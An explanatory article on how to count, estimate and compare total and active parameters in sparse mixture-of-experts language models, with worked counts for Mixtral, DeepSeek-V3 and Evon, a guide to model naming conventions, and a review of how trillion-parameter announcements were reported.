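# Total and active parameters: how to read, estimate and compare the size of sparse AI models

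## What total and active parameters count

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with input text. Training sets the parameters' values. For years, one parameter count was enough to describe a model's size because most models were dense, meaning they used practically every parameter to process every piece of text. Many of the largest recent models are sparse. They store far more parameters than they use at any one step, so describing their size takes two counts, the total parameters stored and the active parameters used at each step.

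Total parameters are all the parameters a model stores. Active parameters are the ones used to process a single token, the unit of text a language model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. Dividing total by active gives the sparsity ratio, which is about 1 for a dense model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active, a ratio of about 33. The smaller V4-Flash has 284 billion total and 13 billion active, a ratio of about 22.

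### Where a model keeps its parameters

Counting parameters requires only a little knowledge of a model's architecture, and GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, illustrates most of it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains GPT-2 step by step. GPT-2 has a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, each with its own embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the token inside the model. The length of that list is the model's width. The embedding table alone therefore holds 50,257 × 768 parameters, or 38.6 million.

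The lists of numbers then pass through a stack of transformer layers, 12 in GPT-2. Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so the list for "bank" can include information from an earlier "river". The feed-forward block works on each token separately, expanding its list to a larger inner width and shrinking it back. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the result into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to select the next token.

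Nearly all the parameters are entries in matrices, and a matrix that turns a list of length *a* into one of length *b* has *a* × *b* entries. So the counting is just multiplication. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the rules:

- A feed-forward block has 3 × width × inner width parameters: two matrices up and one down. Designs with a single matrix up have 2 × width × inner width.
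- Attention in its plain form has 4 × width², for four square matrices (query, key, value and output).
- The embedding table and the output matrix have vocabulary × width each.

There are also some normalisation values, too few to matter. GPT-2 uses the two-matrix feed-forward block with an inner width four times the model's width, so each layer has about 7.1 million parameters and the 12 layers have 85 million. The embedding table, which GPT-2 reuses as its output matrix, and a small table for token positions bring the total to about 124 million. The embedding table makes up nearly a third of that, a share that falls quickly as models grow. The textbook's worked problem uses a much bigger dense model with the three-matrix block, in which attention takes a quarter of the parameters in the layers and the feed-forward blocks take the rest.

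### Experts, routers and the formula

The feed-forward blocks hold most of the parameters, so they are the obvious part to make sparse. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single feed-forward block in a layer with several parallel ones, called experts, and adds a router. The router is a small matrix that scores every expert for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer adds up the outputs of the chosen experts, weighted by their scores. The rest of the layer is unchanged, and every token goes through it.

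Experts mostly don't specialize in subjects such as law or chemistry. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the French company Mistral AI's model Mixtral 8x7B, reports which experts the router picked for different kinds of text. The distribution was very similar for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and differed slightly only for a set of synthetic mathematics problems. The router's choices seemed to follow syntax more than subject. For example, the word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, and so did indentation. Each expert is a block within one layer, not a model that could run alone. The router chooses again at every layer, so Mixtral's "8 experts" are 8 in each of 32 layers, or 256 separate blocks.

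Call the parameters that every token uses *S*, the number of experts per layer *E*, the number the router selects *k*, and the size of one expert, added up over all the layers, *P*. Then:

total = *S* + *E* × *P*

active = *S* + *k* × *P*

*S* covers attention, the embedding table, the output matrix and the routers. It also includes the shared experts that some models have, which run for every token whatever the router does. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka sets out the sum in nearly this form and points out that the sparsity ratio isn't *E* divided by *k*, because both counts include *S*. The ratio is always lower than that.

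*Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (Liew, Shinzato and Dong, 2026) gives a more compact formula. Excluding embeddings, the total is layers × width² × (4 + 3*E*/*g*), where *g* is the width divided by the expert's inner width. Replacing *E* with *k* gives the active count. The formula allows a quick estimate from four or five published dimensions, but the 4 assumes plain attention, and many models use a variant with fewer parameters.

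Authors define sparsity differently, so a reader has to check which definition each one uses. Liew and colleagues use "expert sparsity" for *E*/*k*. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), a study of how sparse such models should be, uses "sparsity" for the share of experts that are inactive. Its lay summary uses the word for active parameters divided by total parameters. For Mixtral, these three measures are 4, 0.75 and 0.28, and the sparsity ratio defined above is 3.6.

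### Counting Mixtral 8x7B

Mixtral is still a good model for counting parameters because every layer is alike and Jiang and colleagues published all the dimensions, though it dates from December 2023 and Mistral AI has since retired it. The model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Each expert has an inner width of 14,336, and the router selects 2 of 8 experts. The vocabulary has 32,000 entries.

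Attention runs as parallel "heads". Mixtral has 32 heads for queries but only 8 for keys and values, so the key and value matrices are each a quarter of the size of the query matrix. The four attention matrices therefore add up to 2.5 × width² parameters instead of 4 × width².

| Part | Calculation | Total (billions) | Active (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 = 176 million each; 8 stored and 2 used per layer; 32 layers | 45.10 | 11.27 |
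| Attention | 2.5 × 4,096² = 41.9 million per layer; 32 layers | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Embedding table and output matrix | 2 × 32,000 × 4,096 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Routers | 4,096 × 8 per layer; 32 layers | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Sum | | 46.70 | 12.88 |

The sums match the 46.7 billion total and 12.9 billion active parameters reported in Mistral AI's launch announcement, *Mixtral of experts* (2023). The compact formula gives 47.2 billion and 13.4 billion, each about 0.5 billion too high. Assuming full-size key and value matrices adds 0.8 billion, and leaving out the embedding table and output matrix removes 0.26 billion.

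You can also check the total from the size of the download, without knowing the architecture. The copy of Mixtral in MLX Community's *Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct-v0.1*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, takes up 93.4 GB. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter, that is 46.7 billion parameters. The check works only if you know the precision. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters, but its download is 60.8 GiB (about 65 GB) because OpenAI compressed the expert weights to 4.25 bits each, as the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains. You can't check the active count this way because it depends on how many experts the router selects, which has to come from the model's configuration.

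The active count also depends on whether you include the embedding table. The model looks up only one row of the table for each token, so counting the whole table, as the sum above does, overstates the parameters used. OpenAI excludes the table from the active count for gpt-oss but includes the output matrix. The choice changes Mixtral's active count by 1%, but including the table would raise gpt-oss-120b's count by 11%, from 5.1 billion to about 5.7 billion, because that model has a large vocabulary and few active parameters.

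### Why "8 times 7" is not 56

The name "8x7B" looks like a multiplication, and some writers have read it as one. Maginative's news article *Mistral Unveils Mixtral 8x7B* gives the model 56 billion total parameters. *Aurora* (2023), a paper on adapting the model to Chinese, describes it as 8 experts with 7 billion parameters each.

The 7 in Mixtral 8x7B comes from Mistral 7B, an earlier dense model. According to Jiang and colleagues, the two have the same architecture, except that Mistral 7B has one feed-forward block per layer instead of eight. In the formula, Mistral 7B is *S* + *P*: about 1.6 billion shared parameters plus 5.6 billion in feed-forward blocks, or 7.2 billion in all. Multiplying that by 8 gives 57.9 billion, but this counts the attention and vocabulary matrices eight times, and Mixtral stores them once. Subtracting the seven surplus copies, 11.2 billion parameters, leaves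 46.7 billion. Similarly, the active count is two times 7.2 billion, or about 14.5 billion, minus one surplus copy of the shared part, which leaves 12.9 billion. Wolfe, in *Mixture-of-Experts (MoE)*, quotes a Hugging Face explainer that makes this point in round numbers: with two experts per token, the model runs like one with 12 billion parameters, rather than the 14 billion you would get by doubling 7.

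The two formulas also give a quick test of any published pair of figures. Subtracting active from total cancels *S* and leaves (*E* − *k*) × *P*. For Mixtral, the difference is 46.7 − 12.9 = 33.8 billion. Dividing by *E* − *k* = 6 gives 5.6 billion per expert, which leaves 1.6 billion shared, and both are the correct values. Maginative's article pairs its 56 billion total with 12 billion active. The same steps then give 7.3 billion per expert and −2.7 billion shared, so at least one of the article's figures must be wrong.

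A parameter split can match a model's total and still give the wrong active count, so both sums are worth checking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) splits Mixtral into about 5 billion parameters for attention and 8 × 5.25 billion for experts, which adds up to 47 billion. With two experts active, the same split gives 5 + 2 × 5.25 = 15.5 billion, but the guide rounds this to "≈ 13B".

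Official pages aren't immune. Microsoft's *mistralai-Mixtral-8x7B-v01*, a catalogue entry, introduces a model "with 7 billion parameters" and a few lines later gives 46.7 billion. Mistral AI's *Mixtral 8x7B*, the company's own documentation, has "45B total" in its summary and 47 in its table. (The experts alone come to 45 billion, which may be where that figure came from.)

### A wider gap: DeepSeek-V3

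Mixtral has 3.6 times as many total parameters as active ones. More recent designs use many more experts, each much smaller, and the ratio is higher. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active, a ratio of 18.

Zhang and Su (2025), in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models*, calculated the total from the published dimensions. The model is 7,168 wide and has 61 layers, the first three of which have ordinary feed-forward blocks. Each of the other 58 stores 257 experts, 256 for the router to choose from and one shared. Each expert has an inner width of only 2,048, which gives it 44 million parameters, so the experts hold 656 billion in all. Attention adds 11.4 billion, the embedding table and output matrix 1.9 billion, the three ordinary blocks 1.2 billion and the routers 0.1 billion, for a total of 671 billion.

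Raschka notes that nine experts run per token in each of those layers, eight chosen by the router plus the shared one. Across the 58 layers, these active experts hold 23 billion parameters. Adding everything outside the experts gives 37.6 billion active parameters, or 36.6 billion without the embedding table, which is consistent with DeepSeek's rounded figure of 37 billion. Attention accounts for under 2% of DeepSeek-V3's total parameters and about 30% of its active ones. The ratio of total to active parameters is 18, so the ratio of total to active experts in each layer, which is 257 to 9 or about 29, overstates the model's sparsity.

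### What each number governs

The total parameter count determines how much storage and memory a model needs. The router may pick any expert for the next token, so every expert must be in the chip's fast memory, as the research firm SemiAnalysis notes in its glossary entry *Active parameters*. The memory needed for the weights is the total count times the bytes per parameter. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 needs about 671 GB, more than eight 80 GB chips can hold. At 16 bits it needs twice that. Precision can matter as much as the count. DeepSeek stores V4-Pro's routed experts at 4 bits, so its 1.6 trillion parameters should need somewhat over 800 GB, not far above what V3 needs at 8 bits with fewer than half as many parameters.

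Besides its weights, a model generating text has to keep attention data in memory for every earlier token in the conversation (the "KV cache"), and neither parameter count predicts how large this cache will be. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports about 70 KB per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 516 KB for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with fewer total parameters. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the cache would take up about 7 GB for DeepSeek-V3 and 52 GB for Llama.

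The number of active parameters roughly determines how much arithmetic a model does per token. Zhao and colleagues calculated the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplications and additions, needed to train on one token. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 250 billion and the dense Llama model 2,448 billion. DeepSeek-V3 stores two thirds more parameters than the Llama model but does about a tenth of the arithmetic, in line with its 37 billion active parameters against Llama's 405 billion. Estimates of training compute therefore start from the active count.

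Active parameters are a less accurate guide to arithmetic per token when the text is long. Attention compares each token with the ones before it, so its work grows with the length of the text while the parameter count stays the same. By the textbook's estimate, in a dense model about 8,000 wide, attention overtakes the rest of the training arithmetic at around 64,000 tokens. On long texts, a model whose attention design needs less arithmetic can therefore use less in total than a model with fewer active parameters. DeepSeek's report says that at a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro uses 27% as much arithmetic per token as the earlier V3.2, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters.

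Serving speed depends on both the total and active parameter counts. Mistral AI's announcement claimed that Mixtral runs at the same speed and cost as a 12.9-billion-parameter model. A month later, Jiang and colleagues were more careful, saying that the active count tracks compute but leaves out memory requirements and how well the hardware is used. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the weights from memory as well as multiply with them. For a single user, Mixtral needs only about 12.9 billion parameters per token. But a server handles many users' tokens at once, and these go to different experts. If routers chose at random, a given expert would go unused by a batch of 16 tokens only 1% of the time (0.75 to the power of 16), so the chip would fetch nearly all 46.7 billion parameters while still doing 12.9 billion parameters' worth of arithmetic for each token. That one fetch serves all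 16 users, which is why sparse models do best with large batches. Big models also spread their experts over many chips, and sending tokens between them takes time that neither count includes. Raschka advises using the total for memory, the active count as a first guess at compute, and a benchmark for speed.

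## Reading model names and published sizes

Most readers get a parameter count from a model's name or from its card, the page a developer publishes with the model's files. Names follow no standard, so the first number in a name can be the total parameter count, the active count or the number of experts.

| Label | Example | What the label gives | Total and active (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8x7B | Mixtral | Experts per layer, then the size of a related dense model | 46.7 and 12.9 |
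| 235B-A22B | Qwen3 | Total, then active | 235 and 22 |
| 17B-128E | Llama 4 Maverick | Active, then number of experts | 400 and 17 |
| 120b | gpt-oss | Total, rounded | 117 and 5.1 |
| E4B | Gemma | "Effective" size, without some embedding tables | Total above 4 |
| No number | DeepSeek-V3 | Nothing about size | 671 and 37 |

The "A" form is the most informative. The model card for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, lists 80 billion total parameters and 3 billion activated, as the name suggests. But developers round these numbers, and not always to the nearest billion. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes Evon, which the Indian company Gnani.AI built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano 30B-A3B. Evon kept the "30B-A3B" label but has 31.75 billion total parameters and 3.31 billion active. Gnani.AI's larger vocabulary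 added only 0.17 billion parameters, so NVIDIA's "30B" model already had about 31.6 billion.

Meta's Llama 4 labels, "17B-16E" and "17B-128E", give the active size and the number of experts but not the total size, which can't be found by multiplying the two. For Maverick, the 128-expert model, 17 billion × 128 is about 2.2 trillion, but *Percent Active Parameters per Token*, Raschka's list of 75 models, gives a total of 400 billion. Reading "17B" as the total would underestimate the memory Maverick needs by a factor of more than 20.

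The "120b" in gpt-oss-120b gives the model's total parameter count but not its active count. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* lists 5.1 billion active parameters, with 4 of 128 experts running per token. The smaller gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion total parameters and 3.6 billion active. NVIDIA (2025) rounds these to 20 billion and 4 billion in its catalogue, which lowers the sparsity ratio (total divided by active) from 5.8 to 5.

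The "A" in Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B marks the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, while the "E" in Gemma E4B marks an effective size that leaves out large embedding tables. Those tables can stay outside the chip's fast memory, but they are still part of the download, so E4B has considerably more than 4 billion parameters in total.

Words like "Flash" and "Small" are poor guides to size, even within one company. Raschka lists Mistral Small 4 at 119 billion parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Flash has 284 billion. Its successor, V4.1-Flash, has 552 billion, or much more depending on what you count.

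### Why careful sources disagree

A published total may leave out whole parts of the model. People most often disagree about whether to count lookup tables for word sequences and modules that predict extra tokens.

| Model | Main network | Lookup tables | Prediction module | Sum | Published as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | none | 14 | 685 | 671 or 685 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 284 | none | 20 | 304 | 284 or 304 |
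| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 | 51 | 4 | 180 | 125, 176 or 180 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 552 | 196 | about 14 | about 763 | 552 |
| LongCat-2.0 | about 1,500 | 135 | size not given | over 1,600 | 1,600 |

*(All figures in billions of parameters.)*

**Prediction modules.** A multi-token prediction (MTP) module is a set of extra layers that learn to predict tokens beyond the next one. It can speed up text generation by drafting a few tokens for the main network to check in a single pass, but the main network also works without it. In *Total vs Active Parameters*, Narahari (2026) attributes the difference between the two DeepSeek-V3 figures to a 14-billion-parameter MTP module, which is in the published files but not in the headline total.

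A model can seem to grow when its published total includes an optional module that an earlier figure left out. NVIDIA (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 284 billion total parameters, while its page on the July update, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026), lists 304 billion. Both give 13 billion active parameters. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, DeepSeek only trained the same architecture further, and the additional 20 billion parameters belong to an optional drafting module.

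**N-gram tables** make a bigger difference. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens. An n-gram table works like the embedding table but has rows for short sequences, so the model can look up a phrase as well as its separate words. Each token needs only a few rows, however large the table is. The Qwen team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes the extra arithmetic per token as negligible. The text alone determines which rows to look up, so the server can fetch them early. The table can therefore be kept in ordinary computer memory, whereas experts have to be in the chip's fast memory.

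Qwen's card for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, reproduced in Unsloth's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next GGUF*, lists 125 billion parameters with 6 billion activated, and separately lists 51 billion in n-gram embeddings and 4 billion in an MTP module. The n-gram embedding table has 20 million rows, which makes 51.2 billion parameters at the model's width of 2,560. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* includes the table and reports a total of 176 billion. lesj0610's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next NVFP4* lists the full 16-bit files at 360.0 GB, or 180 billion parameters at 2 bytes each. All three totals are correct, but the ratio of total to active parameters is 21 using 125 billion and 30 using 180 billion.

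Developers differ on whether to count n-gram tables in a model's published size. The Chinese company Meituan counts them. Its model card, *LongCat-2.0*, gives 1.6 trillion total parameters, including 135 billion n-gram parameters. A breakdown by kernelpool in *LongCat-2.0-3bit-UVMAX*, a compressed copy, supports this, with 1.47 trillion parameters in experts, 135 billion in n-gram tables and 31 billion in attention and dense blocks. DeepSeek leaves its tables out. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), gives 552 billion "backbone" parameters and 196 billion in tables it calls Engram, but its launch announcement (2026) gives only "552B-parameter MoE". Under Meituan's convention, V4.1-Flash would have 748 billion parameters.

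Leaving the tables out of a model's total also affects comparisons. According to DeepSeek's report, V4.1-Flash achieves results comparable to V4-Pro's with a third of the total parameters, but the fraction is nearly half when the tables are included.

I would count the tables for storage and leave them out when estimating arithmetic.

**Embeddings and vision encoders.** Evon's count of 3.31 billion active parameters leaves out the input embedding table, as do NVIDIA's convention and OpenAI's count for gpt-oss. Including the table gives 3.75 billion, 13% more. Models that accept images also have a vision encoder, a separate network that turns pictures into token-like inputs. According to eliebak's *MoE Model Sparsity*, Mistral Large 3 has 673 billion total and 39 billion active parameters without its encoder, and 675 billion and 41 billion with it. Raschka's list mixes the two conventions,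 giving 673 billion total and 41 billion active. The error is small here but would be large for a model with an n-gram table.

### Packed files and automatic counters

Hugging Face displays a parameter count beside many models. According to Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing*, the site reads the type and dimensions of each matrix from the file's header. Adding up the matrix entries gives the right total when each entry is one parameter. Compressed files often pack several parameters into one entry, which makes the total wrong, as a user warns in the forum thread *Less Trainable Parameters after quantization*.

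One converted copy of gpt-oss-120b, uploaded by 66ton99, is listed on the site with "19B params", probably because the site counts stored entries, which can each hold several parameters. The feed-forward blocks hold 114.7 billion of the model's 116.8 billion parameters, according to SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss-120b*. Eight 4-bit values fit in a 32-bit entry, so these parameters would take up 14.3 billion entries. Compressed weights also need scales, multipliers that each apply to a block of weights. One scale per 32 weights would add 3.6 billion entries, for a total of 17.9 billion. The rest of the model could account for the remaining billion.

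A wrong count isn't always so obvious. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide from the makers of a program for running models, breaks the download down by component:

- 557.2 billion entries in experts, at 4 bits each
- 196.6 billion in the Engram tables
- 7.4 billion in attention, routers and other dense parts
- 2.0 billion in the embedding table, output matrix and normalisation values
- 23.6 billion scales

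The scales aren't parameters in the usual sense. Subtracting them, the Engram tables and the drafting module's roughly 14 billion parameters leaves about 552 billion, which is DeepSeek's figure. Counting each byte of the packed experts as one parameter would give about 508 billion, which is close enough to 552 billion that the error could easily go unnoticed.

Repository size can also be misleading. The official download page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* shows 196 GB, three times the 65 GB that the weights need. Two folders in the repository, "metal" and "original", apparently hold the same weights in other formats. A size check should count only one copy of the weights.

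### When "active" is more than one number

The active count has been fixed for each model so far, but in LongCat-Flash, an earlier Meituan model, it changes from token to token. Meituan's *LongCat Flash Chat* gives 560 billion total parameters and 18.6 to 31.3 billion active, averaging about 27 billion. Some of the experts the router can choose are "zero-computation" experts, which return their input unchanged. The more of these the router picks for a token, the fewer parameters that token uses. During training, a controller adjusts the router to keep the average steady. The average is the right figure for most purposes and gives a sparsity ratio of 21, but the ratio for single tokens ranges from 18 to 30.

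Tables with one number for active parameters don't show when the count varies. LongCat-Flash-Lite activates 2.9 to 4.5 billion parameters, according to *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026), the Meituan paper that introduced it. Raschka lists it at 3 billion.

DeepSeek V4.1-Flash activates 8 billion parameters per token during prefill, when it processes the prompt, and 16 billion during decode, when it writes the answer one token at a time. In most models, each layer computes its own attention data for every prompt token, so the whole prompt has to pass through every layer. In V4.1-Flash, the upper 20 of the 40 layers get their long-range attention data from the output of layer 20, so most prompt tokens can stop there, and only the last stretch of the prompt has to go through the upper half.

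vLLM's breakdown allows a rough check of the larger number. Without the drafting module, the experts hold about 543 billion parameters. The router picks 6 of 384 per layer, which makes 8.5 billion, and the 7.4 billion in attention and other dense parts brings the sum to 15.9 billion.

Which figure to use depends on the workload. For a prompt of 50,000 tokens and an answer of 2,000, the average is 8.3 billion per token, so 8 billion is a much better guide to the amount of computation than 16 billion. For a short question with a long answer, 16 billion is the better guide. According to DeepSeek's report, the model has a quarter of V4-Pro's activated parameters, which matches neither figure. A quarter of V4-Pro's 49 billion is about 12 billion, halfway between 8 billion (about a sixth) and 16 billion (about a third).

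### Checking a stated size against the configuration file

Open-weight models come with a configuration file, usually called `config.json`, that lists their dimensions. With the counting rules from the previous section, it takes a few minutes to check a published size:

1. Find the width, the vocabulary size, the number of layers that have experts, the experts stored and used in each, and the inner width of one expert.
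2. Calculate the size of one expert, then multiply by the number stored and by the number of layers. Do the same with the number used.
3. Add vocabulary × width for the embedding table, and again for the output matrix if it is separate.
4. Subtract the sum from the stated total. The remainder is mostly attention, and in a large sparse model it should be a few percent of the total. A negative remainder means that a dimension, an assumption or the stated total is wrong.
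5. Add the remainder, the output matrix and any shared experts to the experts used. The result should match the stated active count.
6. Look for prediction modules, n-gram tables and vision encoders, and check whether the stated total includes them.
7. Compare the total with the file size of one copy, at the precision of each part.

Evon is a good test because Raj and colleagues published its exact counts. It has 52 layers, but only 23 of them have experts.

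| Part | Calculation | Total (billions) | Active (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 2 × 2,688 × 1,856 = 9.98 million each; 128 stored and 6 used; 23 layers | 29.375 | 1.377 |
| Shared experts | 2 × 2,688 × 3,712 = 19.96 million each; 23 layers | 0.459 | 0.459 |
| Output matrix | 163,072 × 2,688 | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| Input embedding table | 163,072 × 2,688 | 0.438 | left out |
| Remainder | Stated total minus the rows above | 1.040 | 1.040 |
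| Sum | | 31.750 | 3.314 |

Without rounding, the active sum is 3,313,773,760, which matches the published count exactly. The match also confirms that NVIDIA leaves out the input table when it counts active parameters.

The multiplier in the first two rows is 2 because each of Evon's experts has two matrices. This is easy to get wrong, since most recent models use three. A multiplier of 3 would put the routed experts alone at 44 billion parameters and make the remainder in step 4 negative.

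Rounded figures allow only a looser check. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 48 layers, each with 512 routed experts and one shared expert, and each expert has an inner width of 640. The experts hold 121.0 billion parameters and the two vocabulary matrices hold 1.3 billion, which leaves 2.7 billion of the stated 125 billion for everything else. With 10 routed experts and the shared one running, the active count is 5.9 billion without the input table and 6.6 billion with it. Qwen probably left the table out of its "6B" figure, but "125B" is rounded too coarsely to rule out either count.

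### What a complete size statement would contain

Few developers publish everything needed to compare their model with another. A complete statement would give:

- the total for everything in the download, with prediction modules, lookup tables and vision encoders itemised
- the active count, and whether it includes the input embedding table
- the range and average if the active count varies by token, and separate figures for reading and writing if they differ
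- the precision of each main part and the file size of one copy
- the version of the weights

V4.1-Flash, as released in September 2026, has roughly 763 billion parameters, of which 552 billion are in the main network, 196 billion in lookup tables and 14 billion in a drafting module. About 8 billion are active for each token read and 16 billion for each token written. The model takes up about 511 GB on disk, with experts stored at 4 bits per parameter and nearly everything else at 8.

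## Judging a trillion-parameter announcement

Announcements of record-sized models tend to give one number, and for a sparse model it is usually the total. Between June 2020 and April 2022 the record total rose from 600 billion to 174 trillion parameters, nearly 300-fold. Much of the coverage compared these totals with the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, OpenAI's dense model of 2020. Four questions help in judging such a claim:

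1. Is the number total or active? A large total may only show that the developer had a lot of memory.
2. How many tokens did the developer train the model on? Parameters start out as random numbers, and only training makes them useful.
3. Did the developer train the model to completion, or only show that the system could run it? Phrases like "can train" and "up to" often describe a short test.
4. What results did the developer publish, and for which model? Papers often present a whole family, and the best scores may belong to a smaller member.

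The answers vary widely among the best-known sparse models of those years. Google built GShard, Switch-C and GLaM. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) built WuDao 2.0, Alibaba built M6-10T, and a team from Tsinghua University built BaGuaLu.

| Model | Total | Active | Training tokens | Hardware | What the developers showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard, June 2020 | 600 billion | 1.5 billion | 1 trillion | 2,048 TPU v3 cores, 4 days | Translation scores |
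| Switch-C, January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | 1.5 billion | About 500 billion at the last listed score (estimate) | Probably 2,048 cores | Text-prediction scores |
| WuDao 2.0, June 2021 | 1.75 trillion | Apparently unpublished | Apparently unpublished | Supercomputer and GPU clusters | Conference demonstrations |
| M6-10T, October 2021 | 10 trillion | Not stated | About 20 billion (estimate) | 512 V100 GPUs, 10 days | Text-prediction scores |
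| GLaM, December 2021 | 1.2 trillion | 96.6 billion | 600 billion | 1,024 TPU v4 chips | 29 benchmarks against GPT-3 |
| BaGuaLu, April 2022 | 174 trillion | Not stated | Not stated | Sunway supercomputer, 96,000 nodes | That the system could handle the model |

### Large totals, little arithmetic

GShard does well on most of the questions. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that translates 100 languages into English. Every other layer has 2,048 experts, and each token goes to at most two of them. The model averaged 44.3 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, while separate models for each language averaged 30.8. A dense model with 2.3 billion parameters reached 36.9 and took more than ten times as much chip time to train. The main limitation is that GShard only translates, so its size has little bearing on general language models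 like GPT-3.

Lepikhin and colleagues also built a 1-trillion-parameter version. It ran into numerical instability, so they left out its results and kept 600 billion as their headline figure.

Switch-C came seven months later. The design table in *Switch Transformers* (2021) is a good argument against ranking models by total parameters. It compares Switch-C with T5-XXL, an earlier dense Google model, and Switch-XXL, a sparse model from the same project as Switch-C.

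| Model | Total parameters (billions) | FLOP per sequence (billions) | Score after 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL (dense) | 11 | 6,300 | −1.095 |
| Switch-XXL | 395 | 6,300 | −1.008 |
| Switch-C | 1,571 | 890 | −1.043 |

The score measures how well the model predicts text, and closer to zero is better. Switch-C stores 143 times as many parameters as T5-XXL and does a seventh of the arithmetic, yet it predicts text better. Switch-XXL predicts text better than both, with a quarter of Switch-C's parameters and seven times its arithmetic.

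Switch-C's published dimensions confirm both its total and active sizes. Each expert has two matrices of 2,080 × 6,144, or 25.6 million parameters, and each layer has 2,048 experts. The model has 15 layers in the encoder, which reads the input, and 15 in the decoder, which writes the output, so the experts hold 1,570 billion parameters in total. Counting only one set of 15 layers gives 785 billion. A token uses one expert per layer, so the active experts hold 0.77 billion parameters over the 30 layers. Attention adds about as much again, bringing the active total to 1.5 billion and the sparsity ratio to around 1,000. The 1.5 billion figure is too high for any single token, since each token passes through only the encoder or the decoder.

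The paper doesn't give a token count for Switch-C, but it can be estimated from T5-XXL's training. T5-XXL trained for a million steps in total, and about half of that training covered 503 billion tokens, so each step used roughly a million tokens. If Switch-C used the same batch size, it had seen about 500 billion tokens at 500,000 steps.

The fourth question matters most here, because the reasoning tests in *Switch Transformers* used a partly trained Switch-XXL. It scored 87.5 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, while T5 scored 89.3. The gains in text prediction carried over better to factual questions. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, a Switch model scored 47.5, compared with 42.9 for T5-XXL. The GLaM paper later credited the 47.5 to Switch-C, but it probably belongs to Switch-XXL, because *Switch Transformers* reports it directly after that model's results.

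### Trained, or only shown to run

M6-10T has more than six times as many parameters as Switch-C, yet Alibaba trained it on only 512 GPUs. *M6-10T* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes the two stages of training that made this possible. In the first stage, all 48 layers shared one set of weights, so the model had only about 210 billion distinct parameters. In the second, each layer got its own copy of the weights, and the copies could start to diverge. Most of the second-stage model had to be kept in ordinary computer memory, which slowed each step from 14 seconds to about 180.

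The whole run took about 10 days and 15,000 steps. That works out to about 11,000 steps with shared weights, at 14 seconds each, and 3,900 with separate weights, at 180 seconds each. So for about three quarters of its training steps, the model had a fiftieth of its advertised 10 trillion parameters.

M6-10T was also trained on few tokens. Each GPU processed 8 samples per step, and the first stage used 256 GPUs. If samples were 512 tokens long, as in the project's smaller experiments, and the batch size per GPU didn't change, the run covered about 20 billion tokens, or one for every 500 parameters. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens.

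Lin and colleagues reported that the model predicted text better than their earlier 1-trillion-parameter model after training on the same number of samples. They left open whether that would help on practical tasks, and presented the work as a first step in making very large models cheaper to train. The work holds up well as a result about training methods.

BaGuaLu's figure of 174 trillion parameters was even further from describing a finished model. Its developers had written software for training sparse models on China's newest Sunway supercomputer, and in their conference paper they claimed the "capability" to train a model of that size. The Decoder accurately reported that the team trained a model with 1.93 trillion parameters in an initial test and demonstrated that the software could handle 14.5 trillion and 174 trillion.

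Other outlets dropped the distinction. The South China Morning Post reported that the team had used the machine to train a 174-trillion-parameter model, "rivalling the number of synapses in the brain for the first time". Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer* repeated the claim.

Researchers shared the blame with the press. In the Chinese abstract of *Challenges and Measures for Efficient Training of Trillion-Parameter Pre-Trained Models*, Ma, Zhai and colleagues write that they trained the 174-trillion-parameter model, but in the English abstract they write only that such a model "is proposed". The survey *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) then repeated the figure, listing BaGuaLu, dated a year too early, in a table of recently released models and calling 174 trillion record-breaking.

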